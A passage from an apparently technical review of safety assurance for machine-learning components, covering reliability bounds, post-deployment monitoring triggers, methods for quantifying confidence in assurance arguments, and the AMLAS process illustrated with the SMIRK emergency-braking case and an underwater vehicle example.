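$$\frac{2 + 10 \times 0.01}{50} = 4.2\% \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{2 + 10 \times 0.30}{50} = 10\%.$$

The pedestrian detector's recall figures give an overall recall between 0.61 and 0.63. After 400 encounters, 20 of them in fog, the estimated share in fog is between 4.9% and 5.6%. But even ten times as many encounters from July would provide little information about conditions in November.

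### What counts as a failure in open-ended output

A language model that drafts a letter has no specification to violate, unlike a pedestrian detector, which either finds a person or doesn't. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues therefore make every reliability figure conditional on a stated definition of failure and scoring method. For code, failure can mean not passing a set of tests. For legal analysis, it can mean leaving out a decisive point, which may take an expert to notice. For a letter, it may depend on whether the reader likes the style.

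One approach counts a whole task as one trial, even if it takes several prompts. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted 257 short programming problems. Its first answer passed the tests on 47.1% of them, and at least one of three answers passed on 49.4%. Counting a task as a success if any of the three answers passes suits a user who can run the tests and discard the failures, but a user who sees only one answer needs the first-answer rate.

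Grading errors can add more to a measured failure rate than real failures do. Suppose a model is wrong on 1% of tasks, and the grader misses a fifth of the wrong answers and rejects 2% of the right ones. The measured failure rate is 0.8% + 1.98%, or about 2.8%, and most of it comes from right answers that the grader rejected. HIP-LLM takes the scores as given, so an assurance case would need a side-claim about the grader's accuracy, supported by a sample that experts have checked independently. The method could also use scores between 0 and 1 instead of pass or fail, but the case would then have to explain what a score of 0.7 means for safety.

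### What to monitor after deployment

Salako and Muhammad say an ideal log for a driverless car's safety monitor would contain the software version, the inputs to each decision, and tags for the operating conditions. Someone then determines the correct answer using a rule that was chosen in advance and does not depend on the monitor's output. The assessor can use the results for a narrow part of the car's operation, such as one software version at signal-controlled junctions on dry days within a certain speed range.

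The operator also needs to track how often each condition occurs. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) describes adding new counts to the old ones, and pooling counts from a whole fleet because those from a single system update slowly. Running totals can take a long time to reflect a change. If 10% of a vehicle's first 40,000 encounters were in murky water and half of the next 1,000 are, the running share rises only to 11%. A separate count for the latest month would show the change at once. Pooling across a fleet can also hide a single vehicle's move to a difficult site.

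Total variation distance, a common measure of how much two usage mixes differ, is a poor alarm for this purpose. It is half the sum of the absolute differences in share across all conditions. In the example by Bishop and Povyakalo, the distance between the old and new mixes is only 0.1, yet the bound rises fortyfold. Their formula is a better alarm because it gives the largest share of use that the tests in each condition can support. For the underwater vehicle's limit, that share is the number of clean tests in the condition divided by 166,000. With 83,000 clean tests in murky water, the case holds until murky encounters exceed half of the total.

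Counting works only for conditions on the list. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish three kinds of monitor that can catch other problems. One checks whether the system is within its design domain, another rejects inputs unlike the training data, and the third looks for abnormal behaviour inside the model or in its outputs. SafeML, described in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025), measures the statistical distance between incoming data and a reference set. This requires no labels, but the model may handle an unfamiliar input correctly and a familiar one unsafely.

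Monitors can also fail. In October 2024, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system, FSD, and has since upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis. NHTSA suspects that FSD does not detect when poor visibility has degraded its performance, and so does not warn the driver properly. It lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In a later request for information, NHTSA describes glare, fog and airborne dust as "relatively common" conditions. An assurance case that relies on a visibility monitor therefore also needs the monitor's failure probability, measured in the conditions it is supposed to recognise.

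### When to reopen the case

*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes systems in which operational monitoring can trigger new assurance evidence and a renewed safety evaluation. For the probabilistic arguments covered here, the team should agree on the triggers before deployment:

| Change | What it undermines | First response |
|---|---|---|
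| A condition exceeds the share of use that its tests support | The bound on the overall failure rate | Restrict use in that condition or test more there |
| The system meets conditions outside its design domain | The list of situations | Withdraw to a safe state, then decide whether to extend the domain |
| Dangerous mistakes are more frequent than the limit can explain | The estimated failure rate | Recalculate with the failures included and look for a common cause |
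| Engineers retrain the network or replace the camera | The relevance of earlier results | Start a new record and argue separately for reusing the old one |
| Engineers change the planner, the speed or the backup sensor | The limit allocated to the component | Revise the fault tree |
| The definition of failure or the grader changes | Comparisons with earlier results | Rescore a sample of old outputs |

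The third trigger needs a numerical threshold. If the underwater vehicle's detector exactly meets its limit, the chance of at least one dangerous mistake in 10,000 encounters is about 16%, and the chance of two or more is about 1.4%. One mistake therefore deserves an investigation, and two are a good reason to suspend the claim. Finding these mistakes requires checking the recordings after each mission, or at least a random sample of them.

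Reopening an assurance case doesn't necessarily require discarding all the old evidence. California's rules for driverless trucks require 1 million test miles before deployment, and up to 400,000 of them can come from other jurisdictions if the operational design domain was comparable, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. This rule treats each mile as either fully relevant or irrelevant.

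*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) uses conservative Bayesian inference to give partial credit to evidence gathered before operating conditions changed. In its example, an assessor is 90% confident that a car is at least as safe in summer as in winter, partly because difficult scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. Given this confidence, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 failure-free summer ones, and further winter evidence adds progressively less. The calculation assumes that the car itself stays the same, and the paper leaves simultaneous changes in software and conditions to future work.

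## Putting a number on confidence in the argument

A safety case might be written to show that the underwater vehicle's detector makes a dangerous mistake on fewer than 1 in 100,000 encounters. This failure probability can be relied on only if the case is sound. An assessor may think there is a 5% chance that it isn't, for example because all the footage came from unusually clear water. This doubt about the argument can matter far more than the failure probability itself.

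### What a 5% doubt does to a bound of 10⁻⁵

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, combine the two numbers with a formula from nuclear safety guidance:

$$R = P_{ok}\,R_{ok} + (1-P_{ok})\,R_{\neg ok}.$$

P_ok is the probability that the argument is correct, R_ok is the risk if it is, and R_¬ok is the risk if it isn't. With a claimed bound of 10⁻⁵, the overall chance of a dangerous mistake per encounter is:

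| Failure probability if the assumption is false | 5% doubt | 1% doubt | 0.1% doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (nothing known) | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 10⁻² | 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻³ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

In the first row, the assessor has to allow for a mistake on every encounter. With a 5% doubt, the overall risk is then five thousand times the claimed bound, and tightening the bound to 10⁻⁶ would barely change that risk. If she knows nothing about how the detector behaves when an assumption is false, she would have to be 99.9992% sure of the argument to meet the vehicle's limit of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵.

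A fallback bound is easier to get. If she has a 5% doubt about the assumption, she needs a bound of about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ that holds even if the assumption is false. Direct testing can take the place of this bound, since about 2,400 independent encounters without a dangerous mistake would bring the overall risk below the limit, even under the least favourable starting belief. The tests must not depend on the doubtful assumption, so more footage from the same clear water would not help.

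Bloomfield and Rushby call a failure probability in the claim "internal" to the argument and an assessor's belief in the claim "external". They consider an external estimate redundant when the claim already states a confidence, such as "95% confidence that reliability is better than x", but this is right only if the stated confidence covers every doubt. The 97.5% in the detector's claim does not, so the assessor still needs an external estimate.

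### Two supporting claims, with and without dependence

Suppose the assessor has 95% confidence in the robustness calculation showing that the detector meets its limit, and 90% confidence in a direct test showing the same. If either result is enough to establish the claim, and their errors are independent, her remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, so her confidence in the claim is 99.5%.

Now suppose both reports rely on the same footage, which has a 4% chance of being so unrepresentative that both are worthless. Her confidence in each report is still 95% and 90%, so their other sources of error must have probabilities of about 1.04% and 6.25%. Her remaining doubt becomes

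$$0.04 + 0.96 \times 0.0104 \times 0.0625 \approx 0.041,$$

about eight times as large. The second report has added less than one percentage point to the confidence she had from the first.

Dependence has a different effect when the argument needs both claims, for example that the usage weights and the error rates are both right. With the same probabilities, a shared cause makes it slightly more likely that both are true:

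| Relationship between the claims | Confidence if either is enough | Confidence if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 99.5% | 85.5% |
| 4% chance of a shared fault | 95.9% | 89.1% |
| Unknown | 95% to 100% | 85% to 90% |

An assessor who knows nothing about the dependence can use the lower end of each range. This lowers her confidence only slightly when both claims are needed, but it removes the whole benefit of a second line of evidence.

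The underwater vehicle's branch of the argument holds only if all six of its side-claims are true. At 95% confidence in each, the chance that all six are true is 73.5% if they are independent and could be as low as 70% if they aren't. Guaranteeing 95% overall, whether or not the claims are independent, would require about 99.2% confidence in each one.

### Bayesian networks, belief functions and subjective logic

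The calculation with shared footage uses a small Bayesian network. Each uncertain fact is a node, arrows run from the footage to the two reports, and a table gives each report's chance of being right for good and bad footage. Software can do the same calculation for larger networks and update the probabilities at every node when the value of one becomes known.

Bloomfield and Rushby built a network for software testing in which the specification, the system and the test oracle can each be wrong. With inputs they invented, an incorrect system passed its tests 33% of the time, largely because the oracle was poor. Requiring a specification that is easy to test cut this rate to 13%. Confidence in a system that passed rose only from 99.49% to 99.85%, but the inputs already implied about 98.5% confidence before any testing. The network was more useful for finding the weak oracle than for producing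 the final score.

Someone has to identify the dependencies between claims before software can derive a useful network from an argument diagram. The diagram records which claims support which, but not which ones share a cause.

Dempster-Shafer theory lets the assessor leave part of her belief uncommitted. She can assign 0.95 to "the detector meets its limit" and 0.05 to "it may or may not", instead of counting the 0.05 as evidence against the detector. Combining the two reports with Dempster's rule, which assumes independent sources, gives a belief of 0.995 that the detector meets its limit and leaves 0.005 uncommitted.

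Dempster's rule works less well when sources conflict. If the second report supported the opposite conclusion with a strength of 0.90, 85.5% of the combined belief would fall on contradictions. The rule discards that part and rescales the rest, giving 0.66 for the claim, 0.31 against it and 0.03 uncommitted. The assessor would therefore report almost no ignorance, even though the two reports contradict each other. Researchers have proposed many alternative rules, and Bloomfield and Rushby see this variety as a sign that the question is unsettled.

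Subjective logic, which CUBICS uses for its records of each situation, has separate operators for combining different kinds of support. Its OR operator treats the two reports as alternatives and gives a belief of 0.995. Its cumulative fusion operator treats them as two bodies of evidence about one claim and adds up the results they represent. A belief of 0.95 with no disbelief corresponds to 38 successes, and 0.90 corresponds to 18. Together they give a belief of 56/58, or 0.966. The uncommitted part is almost seven times as large as with OR, even though both operators use the same reports and assume they are independent.

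### Twelve techniques and nine counterexamples

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016; journal version 2017), Graydon and Holloway examined twelve such techniques for NASA. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or a related approach, and one used weighted averages. Where they could, they reproduced a technique's published example and then altered it, keeping the original weights and rules so that implausible results could not be blamed on a change in settings. They obtained implausible results from nine techniques. The other three had no example that they could reproduce or usefully alter.

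In six techniques, good evidence can hide missing or contrary evidence. In one argument about 21 hazards, Graydon and Holloway reduced the sufficiency of the evidence for a single hazard from 0.80 to 0.05. The sufficiency of the main safety claim fell only from 0.801 to 0.765, and the technique still rated the argument acceptable. They then merged 19 of the other hazards into one, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it. The main claim's sufficiency dropped to 0.079, and the argument became unacceptable. The results of three techniques depended in this way on how the hazards were divided.

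Some failures were specific to one technique. A Bayesian-network method by Zhao, Zhang, Lu and Zeng gave 89.5% confidence in a system's safety when confidence in the completeness of its hazard analysis was 85%. When Graydon and Holloway reduced confidence in the analysis's completeness to 0.1%, confidence in safety was still 86.4%. Another technique could give very high trust to a hazard log compiled by one hopelessly incompetent engineer and checked by another. Its questions covered whether the engineers were independent, whether they had attended workshops and whether information on their competence existed, but not whether that information was favourable.

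The evidence for the techniques was thin. In an experiment with 31 master's students, one technique's results differed from the students' judgements by about one category on a five-point scale, roughly as much as the students differed from their own earlier answers. But the researchers had used the same experiment to set the technique's parameters. In a survey about another technique, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, but nobody measured whether it did.

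A counterexample shows that a technique can fail but not how often it fails in practice, and some of the altered inputs were extreme. Graydon and Holloway place the burden of proof on the proponents. They suggest testing whether different assessors reach the same score, whether the score holds when the argument is written in a different but equally acceptable way, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents. None of the repairs described below comes with such a test.

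### Assurance 2.0: soundness before scores

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of the counterexamples score an argument that a reviewer should already have rejected. In their method, Assurance 2.0, reviewers first look for defeaters, or possible objections. They must then refute each defeater, change the system or the argument to deal with it, or accept it as a residual doubt with negligible risk. They also check that every claim follows from its subclaims and side-claim. They calculate confidence only after these steps, so a case whose hazard analysis deserves 0.1% confidence would never reach that stage.

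Before accepting a residual doubt, reviewers have to consider how likely it is to matter, the worst harm that could follow and how many similar doubts there are. Ten minor warnings from a program-checking tool may be tolerable when a hundred are not. A doubt that poses too high a risk on its own can't be treated as residual. For the underwater vehicle, unrepresentative footage poses too high a risk unless the assessor has a fallback bound.

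If a system's top claim is about a failure rate, Assurance 2.0 puts that probability inside the claim and requires evidence and a suitable theory for it. According to *CLARISSA Confidence Measures*, a presentation from Rushby's institute, SRI, assessors use the external score to find weak parts of an argument, compare arguments for different levels of risk, and assess residual risks, but not to make overall decisions.

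Bloomfield and Rushby also changed their arithmetic. Their older methods multiplied confidences or added up doubts at every step, which produced very low scores for large arguments. They now choose a rule according to how the subclaims work together. For three subclaims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%, the rules give:

| How the subclaims support the parent claim | Confidence in the parent |
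|---|---|
| All are needed, dependence unknown | 55% |
| All are needed and they are independent | 61.2% |
| All are needed and each builds on the previous one | 76.1% |
| Each covers a separate part of equal weight | 85% |
| One covers everything that the others cover | 90% |
| Each independently removes doubts about the whole claim | 99.7% |

The third row uses conditional confidences of 89% and 95% for the later steps. The range is so wide that, before looking at the score, a reviewer should ask which rule the author used.

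The averaging rule suits some parent claims but not others. In one of their examples, two hazards and a category for everything else carry 60%, 30% and 10% of the risk, and the confidence that the system controls each is 90%, 95% and 80%. The weighted average, 90.5%, is the right confidence in the parent claim if exactly one of the three situations will arise and the claim has to hold only in that one. If the parent claim is that the system controls all three, the confidence is 68.4% if the subclaims are independent, and could be as low as 65% if they are not.

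Weights do answer another of Graydon and Holloway's objections, that splitting a claim can change the result. The unweighted average of two claims at 95% and 50% is 72.5%, but splitting the stronger claim into ten pieces, each at 95%, raises it to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call the example contrived. A more direct answer is to divide the original claim's weight among the ten pieces, which keeps the average at 72.5%.

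Confidence in a side-claim, such as the soundness of the hazard analysis, is multiplied by confidence in the subclaims. If confidence in the hazard subclaims is 90%, then 85% confidence in the hazard analysis gives 76.5%, and 0.1% confidence gives 0.09%. A system with a poor hazard list may still be safe by luck, so the 0.09% measures how much the argument supports the claim, not the probability that the system is safe.

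In *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by not assigning a number to confidence. They label each claim true, false or uncertain, and a false or uncertain side-claim makes its parent uncertain. In their example, a machine-learning tool finds cracks in photographs as well as experts do, but the claim that it matches a physical inspection remains uncertain because experts might find more cracks on site. They warn that a probability would suggest more precision than the knowledge supports. But their method cannot rank the remaining uncertainties, and they have not yet tested it on real cases.

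### A meaning for every link

Bloomfield and Rushby's rules leave the reviewer to decide how each step works. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, make that decision explicit for diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation. They give each goal, assumption and item of evidence an opinion in subjective logic, made up of belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Each link also needs two opinions to state its strength, one about the conclusion if the premise is true and one if the premise is false.

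They tried this on a small argument about two hazards. A true premise gave its conclusion a belief of 0.95, and a false premise made the conclusion false. With no information from the evidence, the top goal was completely uncertain. With perfect evidence, belief in it was 0.86, because each link reduced confidence a little. With mixed evidence, the result was 0.74 belief, 0.05 disbelief and 0.21 uncertainty.

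One goal in the example had no evidence in any of these runs, but this did not lower the top goal's score, because fusing an empty opinion with another leaves the other unchanged. That is reasonable if the missing evidence was only a backup, but a reader who looks only at the top goal would not know it was missing. Graydon and Holloway's complaint about hidden gaps therefore still applies.

The example also assumes that the sources of evidence are independent. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that this is often false, for instance when several metrics rely on the same dataset or model, and leave a systematic treatment of dependence to future work. The evidence in the underwater vehicle's case is dependent in this way, since nearly all of it comes from one detector and one set of footage.

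### The hours behind a score

Graydon and Holloway doubted that anyone could apply the more laborious techniques to a full-sized case. In *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, Diemert and Weber (2026) estimated the work required to use a Bayesian-network method, a Dempster-Shafer method and Certus, their own language, in which assessors describe belief with words such as "low" and "certain". They modelled a representative case as a regular tree with about 226 claims and 132 items of evidence, basing its size on six published cases.

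They then counted the decisions an assessor must make. In the worst case, the assessor chooses every setting by hand, while in the average case, defaults are used for four-fifths of the argument steps.

| Method | Decisions, worst case | Decisions, average case | Hours, average case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 971 | 480 | 14 |
| Dempster-Shafer | 1,716 | 735 | 26 |
| Certus | 10,141 | 390 | 13 |

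The hours come from assumed timings of five minutes per decision about evidence and half a minute per decision about an argument step, which Diemert and Weber say rest on intuition. Most of the gap between the Dempster-Shafer method and the others comes from allowing ten minutes for its two ratings of each item of evidence. If an assessor could give both ratings in five minutes, the 26 hours would fall to about 15. The worst case for Certus is listed as 270 hours, but the paper's own formula and timings give about 94.

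Two working days is a reasonable amount of time to spend on a safety-critical product. In the average case for the Bayesian network, however, software divides influence evenly among a claim's supporting claims, which omits the thinking about dependence that makes such a network worth building. Five minutes is also very little time to judge evidence such as the robustness calculation, whose faults take far longer to find.

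### Scores that change while the system runs

Software can also recalculate confidence during operation. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) does this for a detector of traffic cones at simulated roadworks. In design-time tests, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a recall of about 95.7%. During operation, a monitor examined ten camera frames at a time and recorded a violation for each frame in which the detector missed at least half of the nearby cones.

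With ordinary Bayesian counting, one bad frame after so many successes would barely change belief in the claim. The researchers therefore add the new results to the old opinion, then move some belief directly to disbelief in proportion to the violations. In their simulations, belief in the claim fell promptly after violations and recovered slowly. A run without violations strengthened that belief, and a short night-time run left considerable uncertainty.

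The result works as an alarm, but it is no longer an ordinary estimate of the probability that the claim is true. The threshold is also much looser than the design-time recall. A detector that missed 40% of the cones in every frame would never cause a violation, so confidence in it would keep rising. The method treats successive windows as independent, although the same row of cones may appear in many of them. The monitor also relied on the simulator for the position of every cone, and a car on a real road doesn't have that information.

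In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) use a Bayesian network to adjust confidence to current conditions. Their example is a self-parking car that must not hit pedestrians. They start with a hazard analysis, trace the causes of a collision in a fault tree, and turn each event in the tree into a node. The AND and OR gates become probability tables, which experts fill in and simulation data can refine. Further nodes represent the completeness of the training data, the machine-learning component's uncertainty and the adequacy of testing. As the car drives, readings such as rain, fog and speed enter the Bayesian network, which returns a new confidence score.

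This structure can show that fog affects several parts of the system at once, which an ordinary fault tree tends to hide. But the demonstration used a driving simulator with changing weather and did not test whether low scores coincided with more detection errors. The measure of data completeness is also weak. It divides the number of relevant samples by the total, so thousands of nearly identical foggy images could produce a high score for fog.

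### When to use the score

A confidence score is most useful for comparing ways to improve one argument. Suppose the vehicle's assessor puts the doubt at 5% and the fallback bound at 10⁻³, which gives an overall risk of 6.0 × 10⁻⁵. Halving the doubt would reduce the risk to 3.5 × 10⁻⁵, still above the limit. Tightening the fallback bound to 10⁻⁴ would reduce it to 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. Even if the 5% is only a rough judgement, the comparison is a reason to spend the money on tests that don't depend on the doubtful assumption.

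Setting one pass mark for every case makes little sense, because the confidence needed depends on the fallback bound. With a fallback bound of 10⁻³, the assessor needs about 99.2% confidence in the argument to meet the vehicle's limit, but with a bound of 10⁻⁴ she needs only about 91%. A regulator who required 95% everywhere would accept some inadequate cases with the first bound and reject some adequate cases with the second.

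Scores from different teams are hard to compare unless the teams used the same rules and divided their claims in the same way. Within one assurance case, the overall score can also hide the claim that most needs attention. If nineteen claims have 95% confidence and a twentieth has 60%, their equally weighted average is still above 93%. The reviewer should receive the confidence in each claim, the reason for it and the assumed dependencies. The reviewer should also recalculate the result assuming the most doubtful claim is false.

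## Choosing between quantitative, qualitative and mixed cases

A team that cannot defend a failure probability for its detector can still write a safety case. The best-developed method comes from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a process that runs alongside the development of a machine-learning component.

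An AMLAS case contains many measurements, but it counts as qualitative because the developers don't combine them into one failure probability. They argue instead that they chose the right requirements and that the component meets each one.

### Six stages from requirement to deployment

The right-hand column below applies each stage to the underwater vehicle, with invented details.

| Stage | What the developers produce | Underwater vehicle |
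|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the component, given the rest of the system and its surroundings | Recognise the docking cage in time to stop, with sonar as a backup |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable requirements for performance and robustness | The right label in 95% of frames within 4 metres, down to a stated water clarity |
| 3. Data | Requirements for the data, and separate datasets for development, internal testing and verification | Images from the vehicle's own camera, with all six objects and several levels of silt |
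| 4. Training | The model, a log of design decisions and internal test results | Reasons for choosing YOLOv3 and its detection threshold |
| 5. Verification | Independent results for every requirement | Difficult images that the developers have never seen |
| 6. Deployment | Tests in the complete system, and monitoring of the assumptions behind the case | Docking trials, and a sensor for water clarity |

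At the end of each stage, the developers fill in an argument template in Goal Structuring Notation. They can return to an earlier stage if a result is bad. Hawkins and colleagues expect domain experts or regulators to supply the tolerable risk, so it comes from outside the process, as it does in the probabilistic method.

In the data stage, developers check the data for relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. For a system that reads 43 kinds of road sign, Hawkins and colleagues combine the signs with seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, which gives 16,856 combinations. Few teams could photograph them all, but listing the missing ones shows where the model is untested, and the developers have to explain why those gaps are acceptable.

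The verification team collects images to make the model fail, and keeps them from the developers. Its dataset contains a much higher proportion of difficult scenes than the vehicle would normally meet, so the error rate on it does not estimate the misclassification probability (pmi). A team that wants both quantitative and qualitative evidence needs a second test set drawn from the operational profile, or a record of how the verification team chose its images.

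Hawkins and colleagues also want verification results expressed in terms a safety engineer can use. They remark that proving a network robust to pixel changes below 0.06 is little evidence of how well it performs in rain. Dong and colleagues happened to use the same radius for the underwater vehicle's test regions, and robustness within those regions is likewise little evidence of how well the vehicle's network performs in silty water.

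*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) works through an example in which a car must recognise stop signs. The detector must find a sign in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it, report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. The developers then translate these requirements into one for the model, a mean average precision of at least 0.90.

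That translation loses the limit on missed signs. A detector that finds 90% of the signs, places them perfectly and raises no false alarms scores about 0.90, yet it misses twice as many signs as the first requirement allows. Paterson and colleagues tell developers to justify the threshold, but in this example a reviewer should also insist on a separate limit for missed signs.

The example also shows why deployment needs its own stage. The car's small onboard computer requires a compressed version of the network, which may perform worse than the laboratory version, so the team has to repeat the verification tests on the car's hardware.

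### SMIRK, a published case for one component

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies the whole process to SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that runs in a driving simulator. When the radar finds an object less than four seconds from a collision, a YOLOv5 network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, part of a "safety cage", rejects images unlike the training data. If the first network detects a pedestrian and the second accepts the image, the car brakes at full power.

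The team identified two hazards: missing a pedestrian, and "ghost braking" for something else. They kept the operating conditions as simple as possible, with clear daylight, a rural single-lane road, a top speed of 70 km/h and at most one pedestrian. The main results on 208,884 verification images were:

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
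| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network alone produced too many false detections, and the safety cage solved that problem. Borg and colleagues conclude that the component meets every requirement, but it meets one of them only under a looser limit than the written one. The written requirement allows at most 1% of five-frame sequences to have more than one miss, while the limit in their results table is 3%. With the cage, 2.3% of sequences failed.

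The cage also made the component much worse at detecting men. It added 2,762 misses, all at close range, and 2,546 of them were images of men. The data contain equal numbers of men and women, so the component must have missed about 9% of the images of men taken within 50 metres. That is above the 7% limit, although the pooled rate of 3.2% is within it. Borg and colleagues checked the limits separately for children, whom they considered the most troublesome group, and found no violation.

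Next, they ran the complete system through 25 scenarios with a pedestrian in the car's path. The car began braking at the first opportunity every time but still hit the pedestrian twice. In one collision, the pedestrian started 15 metres away and the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 metres per second. In the other, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and the car slowed only from 16 to 15.99 metres per second. A reviewer should ask why the same brakes barely slowed the car the second time. Both runs count as passes because the test only required the car to start braking.

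None of this gives the chance that SMIRK will hit the next pedestrian it meets. The team chose the 25 scenarios from 2,430 possible combinations to cover pairs of conditions, so the two collisions can't be used to estimate the collision rate. Even 25 randomly chosen scenarios without a collision would be compatible with a rate of up to 11%. The mix of pedestrians in the images roughly follows fatal accidents in Sweden rather than everyday traffic.

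The limits are the weakest part of the argument. The 93% was originally an example in the AMLAS guidance. Borg and colleagues adopted it and confirmed by experiment that it was workable for SMIRK, but they did not derive it from a tolerable number of collisions. However, they published the software, the data and the complete argument, so outsiders can find problems like these.

### Frost, fog and dim light

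Developers using AMLAS list the environmental changes that a model must withstand, such as rain or glare. In *Arguing Reliability of Machine Learning-based Components* (2025), Hu, Di Sandro and colleagues argue that the process doesn't sufficiently address how to assure performance under such changes. Their extension, AMLAS-r, adds an argument that performance will stay "reasonably unaffected" when, for example, frost forms or the light dims.

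The word "reasonably" needs a measurable meaning. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022), uses human vision as the benchmark. If a change to an image doesn't affect a person's answer, it shouldn't affect the model's. The researchers found the limits of human performance in experiments with about 2,000 people, then wrote two kinds of requirement for image changes within those limits. One requires that the model's accuracy not drop, and the other that its answers stay the same, whether or not they were correct.

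For the underwater vehicle, divers could label photographs of the six objects taken at decreasing visibility. If they do as well at 2 metres of visibility as in clear water, the detector has to keep its clear-water accuracy down to 2 metres.

In the Waterloo work, "reliability" means that the error rate doesn't rise when conditions change, even if the pmi is high. A detector that mislabels 10% of objects in both clear and murky water is therefore perfectly reliable. If a detector's error rate rises from one in a million in clear water to one in 100,000 in murky water, it is not reliable in this sense, although it still meets the vehicle's limit of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. The team can use this approach without knowing how often murky water occurs, which makes it useful for a new site with no usage data. Once the team has those data, it can calculate a pmi by weighting the error rate in each condition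 by that condition's share of use.

### Two verdicts on the same detector

Suppose the operator asks whether the underwater vehicle's detector may go into service. The normally trained version scored just above 0.90 mean average precision on test images, both overall and for the docking cage, so a team using the threshold from the stop-sign example would approve it. A team using the invented limit of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous mistakes per encounter would not, because no one has shown that the detector's error rate is close to that low.

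At 93% accuracy and 50 encounters per mission, the detector would give 3.5 wrong labels on an average mission, while the limit allows one dangerous mistake in about 1,100 missions. Many wrong labels are harmless, and the next frame may correct others, but the two standards are consistent only if at most one wrong label in 3,900 leads to a dangerous mistake.

| Question for the operator | Probabilistic case | AMLAS case |
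|---|---|---|
| Which hazards does it cover? | Those to which the team can assign a failure rate | Any that the system's safety analysis traces to the component |
| Can the operator compare the result with a target? | Yes, directly | Only one requirement at a time |
| What does it cost? | Statistical expertise and either many labels or much computing | 34 documents or datasets for one component, and an independent verification team |
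| What data does it need? | A large, fair sample of real use | Examples of every important condition, including rare ones |
| How easily can someone challenge it? | A statistician can recalculate it with other assumptions | A pilot or engineer can question a requirement without statistics |
| Where is false precision likely? | In tight bounds that rest on weak assumptions | In borrowed thresholds such as 93% |
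| What happens after a change? | The team reweights the results, or starts a new record for a new network | The team repeats the affected stages, without a measure of the assurance lost |
| Does it find systematic faults that tests miss? | Only if someone investigates the side-claims | More often, through checks on data, training and deployment |

An advocate of the probabilistic case would say that developers need a target to discover that a detector is thousands of times too unreliable. SMIRK's developers could meet every requirement as they interpreted it and still not know how many people the car would hit. An advocate of AMLAS could reply that a target is little help if nobody can show that a detector meets it. Showing that by testing alone would take about 166,000 encounters, and the robustness calculation has produced figures far below the measured test error.

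Both are right, but the objection to the number is weaker than it seems. A team with 3,000 error-free encounters can justifiably claim, with 95% confidence, an error rate of at most about 1 in 1,000. The operator can then decide whether a detector of that quality is acceptable at low speed with a person watching. Leaving out the target would make the case easier to complete but hide the shortfall from the operator.

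The case for preferring AMLAS is stronger for systematic faults. Suppose the annotators confused the gas tank with the gas canister throughout the data. The network learns the mistake, and because the test labels contain it too, both direct testing and the robustness calculation show very few errors. AMLAS requires developers to investigate how the data were labelled, for example by having experts check a sample. A probabilistic case can include the same check as a side-claim, but Paterson and colleagues object that the template by Dong and colleagues gives no guidance on linking the argument to the work of developing and assuring the model.

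Process evidence has limits too. SMIRK's case included formal inspections of its requirements, but it was still published with the conflict between the 1% and 3% limits. A completed label check also doesn't show how much any remaining errors matter. If annotators mislabel one test image in 1,000, even a perfect detector appears to fail more than 50 times as often as the vehicle's limit allows. The team needs the investigation to find the cause, and the error rate to decide whether the labels are good enough for the claim.

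Some hazards do not appear in a classifier's error rate. In *AI-Enabled Monitoring of Space Robotics Telemetry*, Casey, Naik and colleagues (2025) assessed a system that monitors data from a robotic arm in human spaceflight. Besides recall and false alarms, their argument covers the risk that operators trust the system and become complacent. Similarly, the operator of the underwater vehicle may not watch the next docking after seeing 500 perfect ones.

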